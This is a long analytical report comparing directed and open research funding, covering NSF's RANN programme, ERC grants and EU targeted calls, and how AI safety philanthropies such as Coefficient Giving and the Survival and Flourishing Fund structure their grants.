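In one project, which received $373,700, nurses visited nursing homes and sent medical data to doctors electronically. When considering the grant, the programme manager knew that Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, generally paid for such visits only if a doctor was supervising on the spot. The proposal did not mention this, and RANN did not ask hospitals, nursing homes or insurers to review it. Hospitals and nursing homes later had no interest in copying the experiment because of the payment problem.

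Another project received $914,200 to build models of how urban growth affects land and the environment. Massachusetts, where the researchers worked, was the most likely user, but its officials did not review the project until the second year. At the time of the audit, the state had not decided whether to use the models.

GAO examined only six projects in this much detail, all from before RANN tightened its guidelines on planning for use. It reported, however, that the problems continued afterwards. The choice of reviewers may have contributed. NSF's director said that the eventual users were most often state and local governments or industry, yet programme managers drew about 23% of their reviewers from these groups and about 63% from universities and federal agencies. Asking users for advice did not guarantee a useful answer either. RANN sent 50 outside reviewers its draft calls for research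 on how the federal government shared tax revenue with the states, and about 20 replied within the ten days allowed for comment.

CMR had avoided much of this trouble because the army both supplied the problems and used the results. RANN had to find a separate user for almost every project, and some of its subjects, such as poverty, had no obvious technical solution.

### The scientists' objections and the end of RANN

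Many academic scientists and NSF staff feared that RANN would take money from basic research. Bush had warned in 1945 that under pressure for results, "applied research invariably drives out pure". Basic research grew after CMR, which counts against "invariably". The fear also seems premature in RANN's case at first, because Shultz had offered the increase on condition that NSF ran the programme. Scientists had better reason to worry later, when RANN competed with the rest of NSF for a limited budget.

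A reporter for *Science* wrote in 1971 that critics objected less to applied work than to NSF funding research with a set goal. According to Green and Lepkowski, some NSF staff also disliked the schedules and milestones at RANN, whose first head, Alfred Eggers, came from NASA. Abbate finds that NSF lacked the managers to run large applied projects and that scientists used to working independently would not or could not coordinate.

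In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed RANN's social science and called it "not impressive". It blamed the programme's "top down character", in which RANN staff and users defined the problems more than investigators did. But GAO thought users had too little influence, and repeated the criticism in a second report that year. The two complaints can both be right, because a manager who relies mainly on his own judgement can leave both researchers and users with too little say. The Academy's verdict also applied to a fairly small part of RANN, whose social systems division made about 13% of the awards by value in 1974.

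Richard Atkinson became NSF's director in May 1977 and set up a task force to review RANN. The task force concluded that the programme was a distraction from NSF's main job of supporting undirected research in universities. NSF closed RANN that September and moved the remaining work into a new directorate for engineering and applied science. RANN's supporters believed that Atkinson had rigged the task force against them. The Democratic majority in Congress did nothing to save what it saw as a Republican project.

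### Reputation and record

NSF's histories, which Abbate quotes, treat RANN as a mistake that "lurched forward until 1977". Green and Lepkowski call it a lost opportunity and credit it with many descendants, including the Small Business Innovation Research programme that the Air Force later used for its open topics. They also trace interdisciplinary research at NSF to RANN, although they say its smaller predecessor had already combined engineering with the natural and social sciences.

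RANN's best-documented successes are the programmes it handed to other agencies. Solar and other energy research went to the new energy agency in 1975, work on Chesapeake Bay went to the Environmental Protection Agency, and fire research went to the National Bureau of Standards. RANN was intended to develop ideas and hand them on, so these transfers partly met its aim. But a transfer shows only that another agency took over the work, and Congress moved the energy programme as part of a wider reorganisation. GAO's evidence supports the criticism that RANN planned poorly for how its research would be used. The claim that its science was bad is less well documented and rests heavily on the review of its social research.

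### Cancer and the brain

The War on Cancer, which began the same year as RANN, grew out of the opposite complaint. Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, and her allies thought NIH's peer review gave scientists too much freedom to ignore specific problems. Sampat recounts that they tried and failed to separate the National Cancer Institute from NIH.

NIH's institutes had been using contracts for directed work, including a search for cancer drugs, since the 1950s. A 1965 government review judged such programmes "considerably more variable" in quality than ordinary grants. It also noted that standard peer review was hard to apply to them, so panels used to basic science may have marked them down unfairly. Cancer research had political urgency and obvious users, but cancer is many diseases, and nobody had a drug that, like penicillin, mainly needed a manufacturer. These scientific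 obstacles may explain the lack of quick success better than any fault in how officials ran the programme.

Much of NIH's part in the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in 2013, pays for tools to map brain circuits and record their activity. Neuroscientists are the main users of these tools, so a project is less likely to end as the nursing-home experiment did, with a working method that nobody could afford to adopt. The initiative's effect is still hard to isolate, because neuroscience might have grown quickly without it.

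### Learning from one programme

Gross and Sampat observe that people who call for research on national problems often cite a few famous successes, such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings. Opponents could just as easily cite RANN. Choosing cases by how they turned out does not show how often such programmes work.

One case can still disprove a sweeping claim. After CMR, it is hard to argue that directing research towards practical goals must starve basic science. A case can also show other funders a specific fault to look for, such as the payment rule that stopped hospitals from using RANN's nursing-home system. But one case cannot show what would have happened under another arrangement. RANN combined applied aims, topics chosen by officials, unfamiliar managers and a host agency that largely disliked it. The same research might have done better in another agency, or worse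 with less supervision.

RANN's records would allow a better test. Between July 1971 and March 1974, RANN made 1,229 awards and turned down 1,044 formal proposals. Following similar applicants, some funded and some rejected, would help show what its money achieved. Studying the subjects that moved into RANN from elsewhere in NSF would be more useful for learning about the effects of direction. Researchers could compare earthquake engineering before and after 1971 with a neighbouring field of engineering that did not move, though they would have to allow for the extra money that came with the move.

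## European Research Council grants and the European Union's targeted calls

The European Union has funded both directed and investigator-initiated research from one budget since 2007. Its current framework programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025). In the first four years, about a quarter of the grant money went to "excellent science", mainly through the European Research Council (ERC), which lets researchers choose their topics. Another 59% went to global challenges and industrial competitiveness, mostly through calls on topics that officials wrote.

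### How the two kinds of call work

The ERC accepts proposals in any field, including the humanities, and judges them only on scientific excellence. A council of scientists designs its grants and controls its budget. Early-career researchers can apply for Starting Grants of up to €1.5 million and established ones for Advanced Grants of up to €2.5 million, usually for five years. Grant holders choose their own teams.

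*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) describes how the ERC chose among applicants between 2007 and 2013. Each panel of about a dozen scientists read 100 to 200 short proposals and CVs and rejected most of them. Outside specialists then reviewed the remaining applicants' full proposals, and the panel funded about half. The ERC sets a rough budget in advance for each broad domain, such as the life sciences. Within a domain, it divides the money among panels according to how much their applicants request, so officials do not choose to favor chemistry over physics.

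The ERC awarded €705 million to 421 researchers in its latest round of Starting Grants (ERC, 2026). It awarded €838 million to 319 researchers in the 2025 Advanced Grants, according to EUbusiness' *EU awards €838m for top European scientists to deliver groundbreaking discoveries* (2026). Eunews reports that 3,329 people applied for the Advanced Grants, 31% more than the year before, and that 9.6% succeeded.

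For the targeted calls, the European Commission, the EU's executive, first agrees a multi-year strategic plan. Its staff then write work programmes, which list the topics open for applications and their expected impacts. The main work programme for 2023–24 ran to 3,297 pages and, with an extension to 2025, contained 1,060 topics and other actions. One offered €36 million for research on the late effects of cancer treatment in teenagers and young adults, a subject that came out of a discussion with young survivors.

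Applicants devise their own project within the topic, much as they do under an NIH request for applications. They usually form a consortium, which now averages 16 partners, and commit to deliverables. Reviewers score the science, the likely impact and the quality of the plan. Across Horizon Europe, including the ERC, 16.4% of proposals win funding, up from 12% in its predecessor, Horizon 2020. Reviewers rated more than half of the proposals as high quality, but the budget covered only 30% of those.

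### Winners and near misses

ERC grantees have won seven Nobel Prizes and four Fields Medals. Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023) estimated the grants' effect in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* by comparing winners with applicants who reached the second stage and lost. They studied 6,777 applicants from 2007 to 2013 and followed their publications for up to nine years.

Each panel ranks its finalists and funds them in order until the money runs out, which allows a regression discontinuity design. Winners just above the cutoff did no better than losers just below it on number of papers, journal rank or citations, except in physics, where Starting Grant winners published more. Winners later acknowledged more EU grants in their papers, but not more grants overall, which suggests that the losers found money elsewhere.

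This method could miss a sizeable benefit. Among Advanced Grant applicants near the funding cutoff, winners had published about 20 fewer papers than rejected applicants before the decision, and even that gap was not statistically significant. However, Ghirelli and colleagues excluded rejected applicants who won an ERC grant in a later year. This probably removed some of the strongest researchers from the comparison group, which should have made winning look more valuable than it was.

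The results are better for winners as a whole. Using difference-in-differences, Ghirelli and colleagues found that after nine years Advanced Grant winners had published more papers than the best unsuccessful applicants, and Starting Grant winners had published more in the top 1% of journals. The gains were clearest in fields such as chemistry, medicine and earth science, and came mainly from the winners ranked highest by the panels. The strongest researchers may make the best use of a large grant, or the panels may simply have picked people who were about to improve, as HHMI's judges may have done.

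Ghirelli and colleagues studied papers, citations and later funding. They had no data on patents or policy use and could not find a reliable measure of whether winners took more risks.

### Risky research at the ERC

The ERC's founders wanted it to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Veugelers, who sat on its governing council from 2013 to 2018, tested with Wang and Stephan whether it did so, using a sample of 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013. They had no access to the proposals, so they judged applicants' taste for risk from their earlier papers. They looked for papers whose references included two journals that nobody had cited together before, and scored each new pair as

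*novelty = 1 − cosine similarity*.

Two journals have a high similarity if other papers tend to cite them alongside the same third journals, so a pair from distant fields scores close to 1. In the previous five years, about 14% of applicants had published a paper in the top 1% of their field for novelty, and 27% had published one in the top 1% for citations.

In the raw figures, applicants with a highly novel paper succeeded about as often as others, but they were also more likely to have a highly cited paper, which greatly improves the odds. After adjusting for citations, number of papers, field and other factors, Veugelers and colleagues found that having a highly novel paper lowered an applicant's chances. The table applies their estimates to an applicant who would have a 10% chance with neither kind of paper.

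| Papers in the previous five years | Implied chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly cited nor highly novel | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Highly cited and highly novel | 15% |
| Highly cited only | 20% |

The penalty was larger for early-career applicants and, according to the journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), for applicants outside the top institutions. The penalty shrinks when novelty is defined as the top 5% of papers instead of the top 1%.

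The panels' workload may explain part of this. Novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and gain citations slowly, and panel members with a hundred CVs to read often look up citation counts. Panels also try to reach consensus, which is harder on an unusual proposal. But the panels may have had good reasons for their decisions that are visible only in the proposals. NIH's panels seem to have treated novelty more favorably when renewing grants, but Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty from the funded work rather than from earlier papers, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

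Winning a grant did not make established researchers more likely to publish highly novel work. Early-career winners became more likely to do so than finalists who lost, but partly because the losers published less of it. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that novelty goes unrewarded. If so, open competitions can discourage rejected applicants, who far outnumber winners, from taking risks. But the finding is fragile, since it holds in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences, and disappears under the looser definition of novelty. *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?* (Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz, 2025), which used other measures and applicants from 2014 to 2020, found no significant gain in novelty from ERC funding.

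Both studies rely on papers and leave out patents, policy use and collaboration. Like the NIH evidence, they suggest that letting researchers choose their topics is not enough to produce unconventional science. They do not show that officials would choose more adventurous topics, because neither includes targeted grants.

The ERC also asks experts to assess a random sample of its completed projects. Rodríguez-Navarro (2026), in *Improving disruptive research in the EU*, quotes the main result, that 20% of projects led to breakthroughs and about 58% to major advances, but objects that it lacks empirical support. Random sampling prevents the ERC from showing only its successes. However, the percentages reflect experts' opinions of scientific importance, not counts of papers, patents or uses in policy, and there is no comparison group. The ratings would be more useful if the experts also judged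 work by unsuccessful finalists, without knowing which applicants had won grants.

### Official evaluations and the missions

The European Commission's own evaluations cover a wider range of results, including papers, intellectual property, contributions to policy and collaboration. However, only 983 of Horizon Europe's 15,148 projects had closed at the time of its interim evaluation. Researchers under Horizon 2020 reported 43% of their papers in 2021 or later, after that programme had ended, so Horizon Europe's current paper counts are weak evidence about either kind of funding.

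The best evidence of policy use comes from climate science. The European Commission reports that Horizon 2020 and its predecessor were together the second most frequently acknowledged funding source for research cited in the latest full set of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The reports cite more than 4,500 papers from over 1,200 EU projects. That is a large contribution to advice that governments use, but the total covers all of both programmes, including the ERC, and does not show how much of the research would have gone ahead without EU money.

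The evaluation finds that 81% of Horizon Europe's funding goes to collaborative projects and that the average consortium has grown from 12 partners to 16. These figures mostly reflect applicants following the rules, since many of the calls are designed for consortia, and do not show that larger teams did better research.

The evaluation also provides little evidence on whether the targeted calls achieved their aims, because the work programmes specified topics in great detail but set no indicators or targets for the impacts they describe. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission Communication April 2025* (2025) reports a Commission forecast that each euro will add up to €11 to the EU's economy by 2045, but that figure comes from economic models.

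The five EU missions, launched in 2021, have clearer goals. They received about 10% of the money for global challenges and industry in the 2021–2023 work programmes.

| Mission | Goal for 2030 | Position in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 100 climate-neutral cities | 53 had approved plans, none was yet climate neutral |
| Climate adaptation | Help 150 regions and communities become resilient | Supporting 145 regions |
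| Soil | 100 "living labs" and model sites | First 25 labs set up |
| Ocean and waters | Restore the ocean and inland waters | 225 demonstration sites |
| Cancer | Improve more than 3 million lives | No measure yet |

Most entries in the last column are counts of activities rather than results. A region that receives advice on flooding is not necessarily safer from floods, and the cancer mission's staff are still working out what "improving lives" means for a disease that can return after treatment. By this point mission projects had produced 33 peer-reviewed papers and one piece of intellectual property. These numbers are small, but a mission could succeed without publishing anything, for example if its cities stopped adding to climate change.

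The law that created Horizon Europe required the missions to have indicators and milestones, but the Commission had not finished their monitoring system by the time of the evaluation. In a public consultation, 20% of respondents were satisfied with the missions' progress and 12% were dissatisfied. Many of those consulted for an earlier review, in 2023, had complained of cumbersome and opaque management. An expert group found that missions took hold faster in countries whose policies already had similar aims. Starting in those countries may be sensible, but it makes it harder to tell what the missions added.

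### Why a league table misleads

Rodríguez-Navarro counts papers from 2016 to 2020 in four technologies, including only those whose authors all worked in the EU or all in the United States. His counts imply the following shares of papers among the most-cited 1% in the world.

| Technology | ERC-funded papers | All EU papers | All US papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphene | 0.8% (5 papers) | 0.3% | 2.2% |
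| Solar cells | 1.4% (6 papers) | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Lithium batteries | 2.7% (4 papers) | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Fuel cells | 1.6% (2 papers) | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rodríguez-Navarro stresses how few top papers the ERC funded and concludes that its contribution in these fields is negligible. A supporter of open funding could use the same counts to argue that ERC papers are about three times as likely as other European papers to reach the top 1%. The EU also has a large targeted programme for graphene, so the first row could be mistaken for a comparison between targeted and open funding.

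Comparing the citation records of ERC grants and targeted calls would not be fair, partly because of who applies to the ERC. In the five years before they applied, ERC applicants, including those who were turned down, already had 3.7% of their papers in the top 1% by citations, nearly four times the world average. The ERC could therefore rank first on citations without having improved anybody's work.

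ERC grants and targeted calls also fund different kinds of teams. An ERC grant usually supports one scientist's group at a university or research institute, whose members need papers to advance their careers. Companies have received about €11.9 billion of Horizon Europe's €43.2 billion in grants, and many of them have little reason to publish. A consortium funded through a targeted call may also include hospitals or city governments that joined to try something out.

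Above all, the targeted calls are meant to produce different things from ERC grants. CLIMOS, a project under the health topics, worked on an indicator of where the climate suits leishmaniasis, a sometimes deadly disease spread by sandflies. The indicator is meant to help health officials prepare for the disease's arrival, which it could do without attracting many citations. Higher citations for ERC grants therefore do not show that Europe would be better prepared for leishmaniasis if it moved the money to open grants. The targeted calls may still fail to achieve their practical purpose.

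A better comparison would start with a subject that both schemes fund, such as batteries. Within each scheme, researchers could compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, then see which kind of grant added more papers, patents and citations in policy documents. Ghirelli and colleagues have shown that the ERC's records can support the ERC half of this study.

### The next framework programme

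The European Commission has proposed €175 billion for the next programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034. That is nearly double the current budget in cash terms. On 10 November 2026 the European Parliament's research committee voted for €200 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). Seven university and research associations want at least that much, according to EUA's *Investing In What Makes Europe Strong* (2026). Times Higher Education's *EU would ‘regret’ Horizon Europe budget cuts ‘for years’* (2026) reports that in June universities called plans to reduce the programme's funding an "astonishing act of political incoherence".

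The committee also proposes a council of at least 30 independent experts from science, industry and civil society to advise on priorities and help draft the collaborative calls. The calls would still be targeted, but officials would share control of them with the experts.

The committee asked for strong budget guarantees for the ERC and warned against any weakening of its independence. René Repasi, who is steering one of the two laws through Parliament, argued that researchers are "best placed to judge" which questions have the most long-term potential. The programme's close connection to a new European Competitiveness Fund is one source of concern. The associations accept the connection but want each programme to keep its own purpose, presumably because industrial priorities could otherwise shape the research budget.

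None of this is settled, and the ERC's budget after 2028 still depends on negotiations. The Brussels Times reports that the full Parliament has to approve the committee's position, and that negotiations can start only once member states agree on their own position, including how much to spend. On 3 December the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced an extra €700 million for the ERC as part of a campaign to attract researchers to Europe, along with proposals to protect scientific freedom (EconoTimes' *EU announces €700 million for research council grants* (2026)).

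Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economy proposed doubling the EU's support for fundamental research through the ERC. Rodríguez-Navarro considers that reasonable but not enough to catch up with the United States or China. The results for near-miss applicants are more relevant to the decision, because a larger budget would fund people who now fall just below the cutoff. In the ERC's early years, a grant made no detectable difference to the papers of most applicants near the cutoff. However, many of those who were rejected found other money, which could have gone to someone else if the ERC had funded them. Today's near-miss applicants may also be stronger, because fewer than one in ten applicants for an Advanced Grant now succeeds.

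## How AI safety funders combine calls, open applications and general support

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, mixes open and targeted grants within one programme and sometimes within one call, whereas the European Union runs them under separate rules. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

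When Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, very few people worked in the field. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it mostly funded training programmes and new research centres, and gave them a lot of flexibility because it had no clear strategy. By early 2025, its technical team believed that more capable AI systems had made safety experiments more useful, and that the field was short of money and people rather than promising lines of research. The team decided to publish a list of research topics.

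### The 2025 technical call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for research in 21 areas, grouped into five clusters, with more available if the applications were good enough. The main concern was misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody gave it.

| Cluster | Main idea | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
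| Adversarial machine learning | One team tries to make a system safe and another looks for failures | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Study how models might deceive the people who train and test them | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | Use a model's internal workings to predict, monitor or change its behaviour | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | Predict behaviour from theory, without understanding every detail of a model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
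| Alternative approaches | Clarify the risks, or find new ways to align superintelligence | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund the eight favourites, and advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid the three with a high bar. One of these was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning new research agendas for AI systems far more capable than people. Yet it also wrote that it was far from confident that any existing technique would keep working on such systems. It did not rule out funding new agendas, and some of the other areas included theoretical work on the same problem, but it encouraged experiments on today's models much more.

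Open Philanthropy described the areas on its list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and expected its priorities to change. It did not present the list as a ranking of importance. A funder has some reason to favour subjects it can judge, as the smaller defence agencies found when open topics brought them proposals they could not review. But the list then depends partly on whom the funder employs.

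The call resembled an NIH request for applications but was looser. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas and welcomed people who had barely thought about the topics.

Applicants could also request different types of grant, usually worth between $50,000 and $5 million. A researcher could request computing costs alone, or salaries and expenses for a single project lasting six months to two years. New professors could apply for start-up funding for a laboratory, which comes close to funding a person. Existing research organisations could apply for general support, and founders could apply for money to start new ones, though the standard for founders was higher. The same call could therefore fund both researchers tied to a single project and organisations free to set their own priorities.

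The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. It then invited promising applicants to send a fuller plan and aimed to decide within about two months of receiving it. Applicants could submit several ideas and did not have to be sure they would accept a grant. A short first step should matter most to researchers from other fields, who might not write a long proposal for a funder they do not know. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open until 15 July for people revising their ideas and for exceptional late entries.

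### What the technical team funded

The technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, totaling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. Coefficient Giving says the call helped produce the increase. These totals also include grants made outside the call, such as general support for the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research. They do not show how much the call itself distributed, or how the money was divided among the 21 areas.

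The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports an award of $412,500 over two years for work on making AI systems safer and more reliable, which illustrates the scale of an ordinary academic project. The call invited this kind of project, though this grant may not have come through it.

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had only three grantmakers in late 2025, according to its job notice *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). If all three had been there throughout the year, each would have handled about 70 grants worth more than $50 million in total. The team said it had to "aggressively triage" proposals. It hoped that more staff would let it update and reopen the call, perhaps permanently, because researchers had kept asking for money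 all year.

By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, this shortage of evaluators may have given applicants more influence over the research than one would expect from the length of the list.

### Proposals, renewals and new organisations

By May 2026 Coefficient Giving's AI grants came from three sources. Some began as proposals, submitted through a call or otherwise, which staff often helped to reshape. Others were renewals, where staff emphasised expanding the organisations that had done best. The rest went to new projects planned by staff, who identified a gap in the field, recruited a founder and helped the project get started.

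Staff were spending more time creating projects, because they expected powerful AI sooner and had received no good applications for much of the work they wanted done. For example, they wanted a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors.

To make room for this work, Coefficient Giving closed its call on AI governance, which covers the laws, policies and company practices that might reduce the risks. It had originally hoped to keep the call open indefinitely. Its *Request for Proposals* gives the closing date as 25 January 2026 and says that staff would spend more time finding and filling critical gaps. The technical call had closed the year before.

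In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of the governance team distinguishes "passive grantmaking", which is investigating renewals and incoming applications, from "active grantmaking", which is defining a project, finding someone to lead it and persuading that person to take the money. The founder can then reshape the project around their own strengths and views. Active grantmaking therefore gives the funder more say than a call does over which problem to tackle, but it can still leave the founder considerable choice about how.

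Directed funding is not always active grantmaking. A call directs research by naming the topics, but the funder still has to wait for applications. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of a fellowship with the technical team, classifies writing part of a future call as passive grantmaking.

Creating an organisation takes more staff time per dollar at first, but Coefficient Giving believes this can be worthwhile if the organisation grows. Its letter cites MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with about 100 fellows. This example supports small early grants well, but it is weaker support for creating organisations, because students came up with the programme. A closer precedent is the Center for Global Development, a think tank that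 the philanthropist Ed Scott helped to start. Both examples are successes, so neither shows how often such efforts fail.

In the letter, chief executive Alexander Berger also warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" in a funder's own plan. He wants staff to take responsibility for whole problems while staying open to grantees who know more. He expects some teams to mainly expand existing grantees and others to mainly create new ones.

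By September 2026 Coefficient Giving was making much larger grants. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. This was the funder's largest AI safety grant, and four times the amount planned for the whole 2025 call. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grant investigator.

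At the same time, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* also lists talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days, so the call combines an open invitation with active recruitment.

Funding for existing grantees has not fallen in absolute terms. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years, a renewal worth more than double what it received in the previous four. Together, these two grants nearly equal Resolution's. So far, the move towards new organisations has been easier to see in how staff spend their time than in which organisations receive the money.

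### The conditions on general support

Under the governance call, Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support than for project grants. It usually reserved general support for organisations with a proven record and expected their plans to stay close to their earlier successful work. It told organisations that wanted to do something very different to apply for a project grant instead.

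This is partly the opposite of a Howard Hughes appointment, which is meant to let scientists change direction. An organisation with general support can still change its plans after it receives the money, but it may hesitate to do so if it expects to apply again on similar terms. First grants under the governance call typically ran for one or two years, at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and Coefficient Giving would consider renewing them once it had more evidence of success.

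A funder that gives general support can still offer advice. The technical team said it wanted to spend more time with its largest grantees, partly to suggest changes that would make their research more useful. An organisation that depends on one funder for much of its budget may find such suggestions hard to ignore.

Coefficient Giving has also offered a more open route. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited organisations and individuals to apply at any time, for full-time or part-time projects. It was mainly for building up the field rather than for research itself, so it was not a substitute for a standing research call.

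### Several judges instead of one

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It asks outside evaluators, called recommenders, to judge the same applications, then combines their judgments through its S-process (short for "simulation process").

Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do. This amount usually falls as the applicant receives more. Suppose a recommender with $300,000 to divide between two groups values the first $100,000 for group X at 9 and the second at 4, and the same two amounts for group Y at 6 and 5. The three best uses are worth 9, 6 and 5, so X gets $100,000 and Y gets $200,000. Tallinn similarly estimates how much good it would do to defer to each recommender. The recommenders revise their figures as they discuss the applications, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

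The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended funding, against an expected $10–20 million. About $9.7 million of this was matching pledges, which recipients receive only if they raise money from other donors. Twelve recommenders took part, six in a main track and three each in tracks on fairness and freedom.

The tracks did little to divide the money by topic. The freedom recommenders were expected to allocate $2–4 million but allocated $13.99 million, more than the $11.82 million that applications concerned with freedom received from all recommenders combined. The fairness recommenders allocated only $1.8 million. In this round, the choice of recommenders seems to have mattered more than the topics of their tracks.

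The recommenders also made very different choices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, was recommended for $1.607 million. Of this, $1.561 million came from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track and nothing from the fairness track. Recommenders may leave an applicant to others who are already supporting it, so a low figure does not necessarily reflect a low opinion. But the process allows a few enthusiasts to get an applicant funded without persuading the other recommenders, whereas the European Research Council's panels try to reach consensus.

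Nearly all of these grants were for general support, sometimes of a particular programme within an organisation. One grant, of $258,000, was for research led by John Wentworth, which is close to funding a person. Applicants chose their own work within priorities that Tallinn had published.

To be sure of consideration, applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first need a Speculation Grant. This is a faster award, approved by someone whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. SFF says that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Most organisations receive this first payment within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. Earlier recipients have to apply again, often to different recommenders.

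Manifund, founded in 2023, gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who choose grants independently and can approve them within days. Its applications and grants are public. In 2025 it made 234 grants totaling about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The fund is in transition, and payments may be slow.

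A large funder can also pay a specialist to choose small grants. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes a programme for academics and independent researchers, funded by $12 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI had too few evaluators to accept applications from everyone, so it considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record. Relying on nominations saves time but makes it harder for researchers the experts don't know to get funding.

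### Calls with a shared research agenda

Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, relies more on targeted calls. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes one such call, which offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for projects lasting one to three years. Proposals had to fit a research agenda on understanding misalignment, finding measurements and remedies that work across systems, and overseeing AI that is more capable than people. Successful applicants could also get computing power and help from software engineers.

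It also joined a narrower call on the risks that arise when many AI agents run by different people or companies interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists five funders, including Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They offered up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for more ambitious ones, over one or two years. Applications closed on 8 August 2026.

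The agenda drew on three recent papers, each from one of the five funders. Like Open Philanthropy's list, it started from what the funders already knew. But one useful selection criterion was whether companies were unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. The funders were testing individual projects for the kind of market failure that Arrow used to justify public funding.

Applicants also had to propose ambitious but achievable milestones. Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects one year at a time, and later payments depend partly on progress towards the goals set in the proposal. This lets the funder stop early, but some applicants worried that they could offer postdocs only one-year contracts. Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance where a university or local law requires it. Otherwise, later funding is not guaranteed, which Manso's model suggests could discourage work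 likely to fail at first.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also run its own calls. Applicants first submitted a short pre-proposal, and those who passed were invited to develop a full one (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Research Grants 2025*). The foundation had earlier awarded Eugene Vinitsky $150,974 to study how AI systems can adapt quickly and safely to new teams (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025).

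Governments use targeted calls too. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of public and private funders. It published a research agenda and offered grants of up to £1 million. The institute was already running several other schemes, and Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) referred applicants to three of them, including bounties for new tests of AI systems.

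The table compares these designs on the five decisions.

| Funding route | Who picks the topic | Person or project | How long the money lasts | How the funder checks progress | Who makes the award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's calls | Funder lists areas, applicant proposes the work | Projects, people or organisations | Often up to two years | Mainly when considering renewal | Staff |
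| Coefficient Giving's general support | Grantee, usually continuing earlier work | Organisation | Varies | Contact with staff, then renewal | Staff |
| Coefficient Giving's new projects | Funder picks the gap, founder shapes the work | Founder and new organisation | Varies | Contact with staff, then renewal | Staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Applicant, within Tallinn's priorities | Mostly organisations | No standard term | New application each round | Tallinn, guided by recommenders |
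| Manifund | Applicant, if a regrantor agrees | Either | Varies | Varies | Individual regrantors |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Applicant, within the fund's remit | Mostly individuals and small projects | Varies | Varies | The fund's managers |
| Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation and Alignment Project calls | Funders set an agenda, researchers propose projects | Project | One to three years in Schmidt's 2026 calls | Schmidt reviews progress yearly | The funders |

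The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is too new to place in the table and made no AI safety grants in 2025. Its programme on "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In mid-2026 it had no open application for this work, so it was choosing both the areas and whom to approach.

### How much they give

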